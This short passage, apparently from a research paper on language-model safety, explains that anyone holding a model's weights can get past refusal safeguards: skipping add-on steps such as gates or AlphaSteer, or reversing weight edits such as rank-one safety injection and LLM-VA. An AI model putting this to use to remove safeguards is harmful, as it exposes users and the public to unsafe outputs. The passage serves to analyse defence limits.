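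Anyone who has the model's weights can get around all of these protections. Gates and AlphaSteer run as extra steps alongside the model, so that person can leave them out. Rank-one safety injection and LLM-VA change the weights themselves, so they still protect people who download the model and use it as released. But someone with the weights can reverse the edit, or go back to the original version if it is still public.
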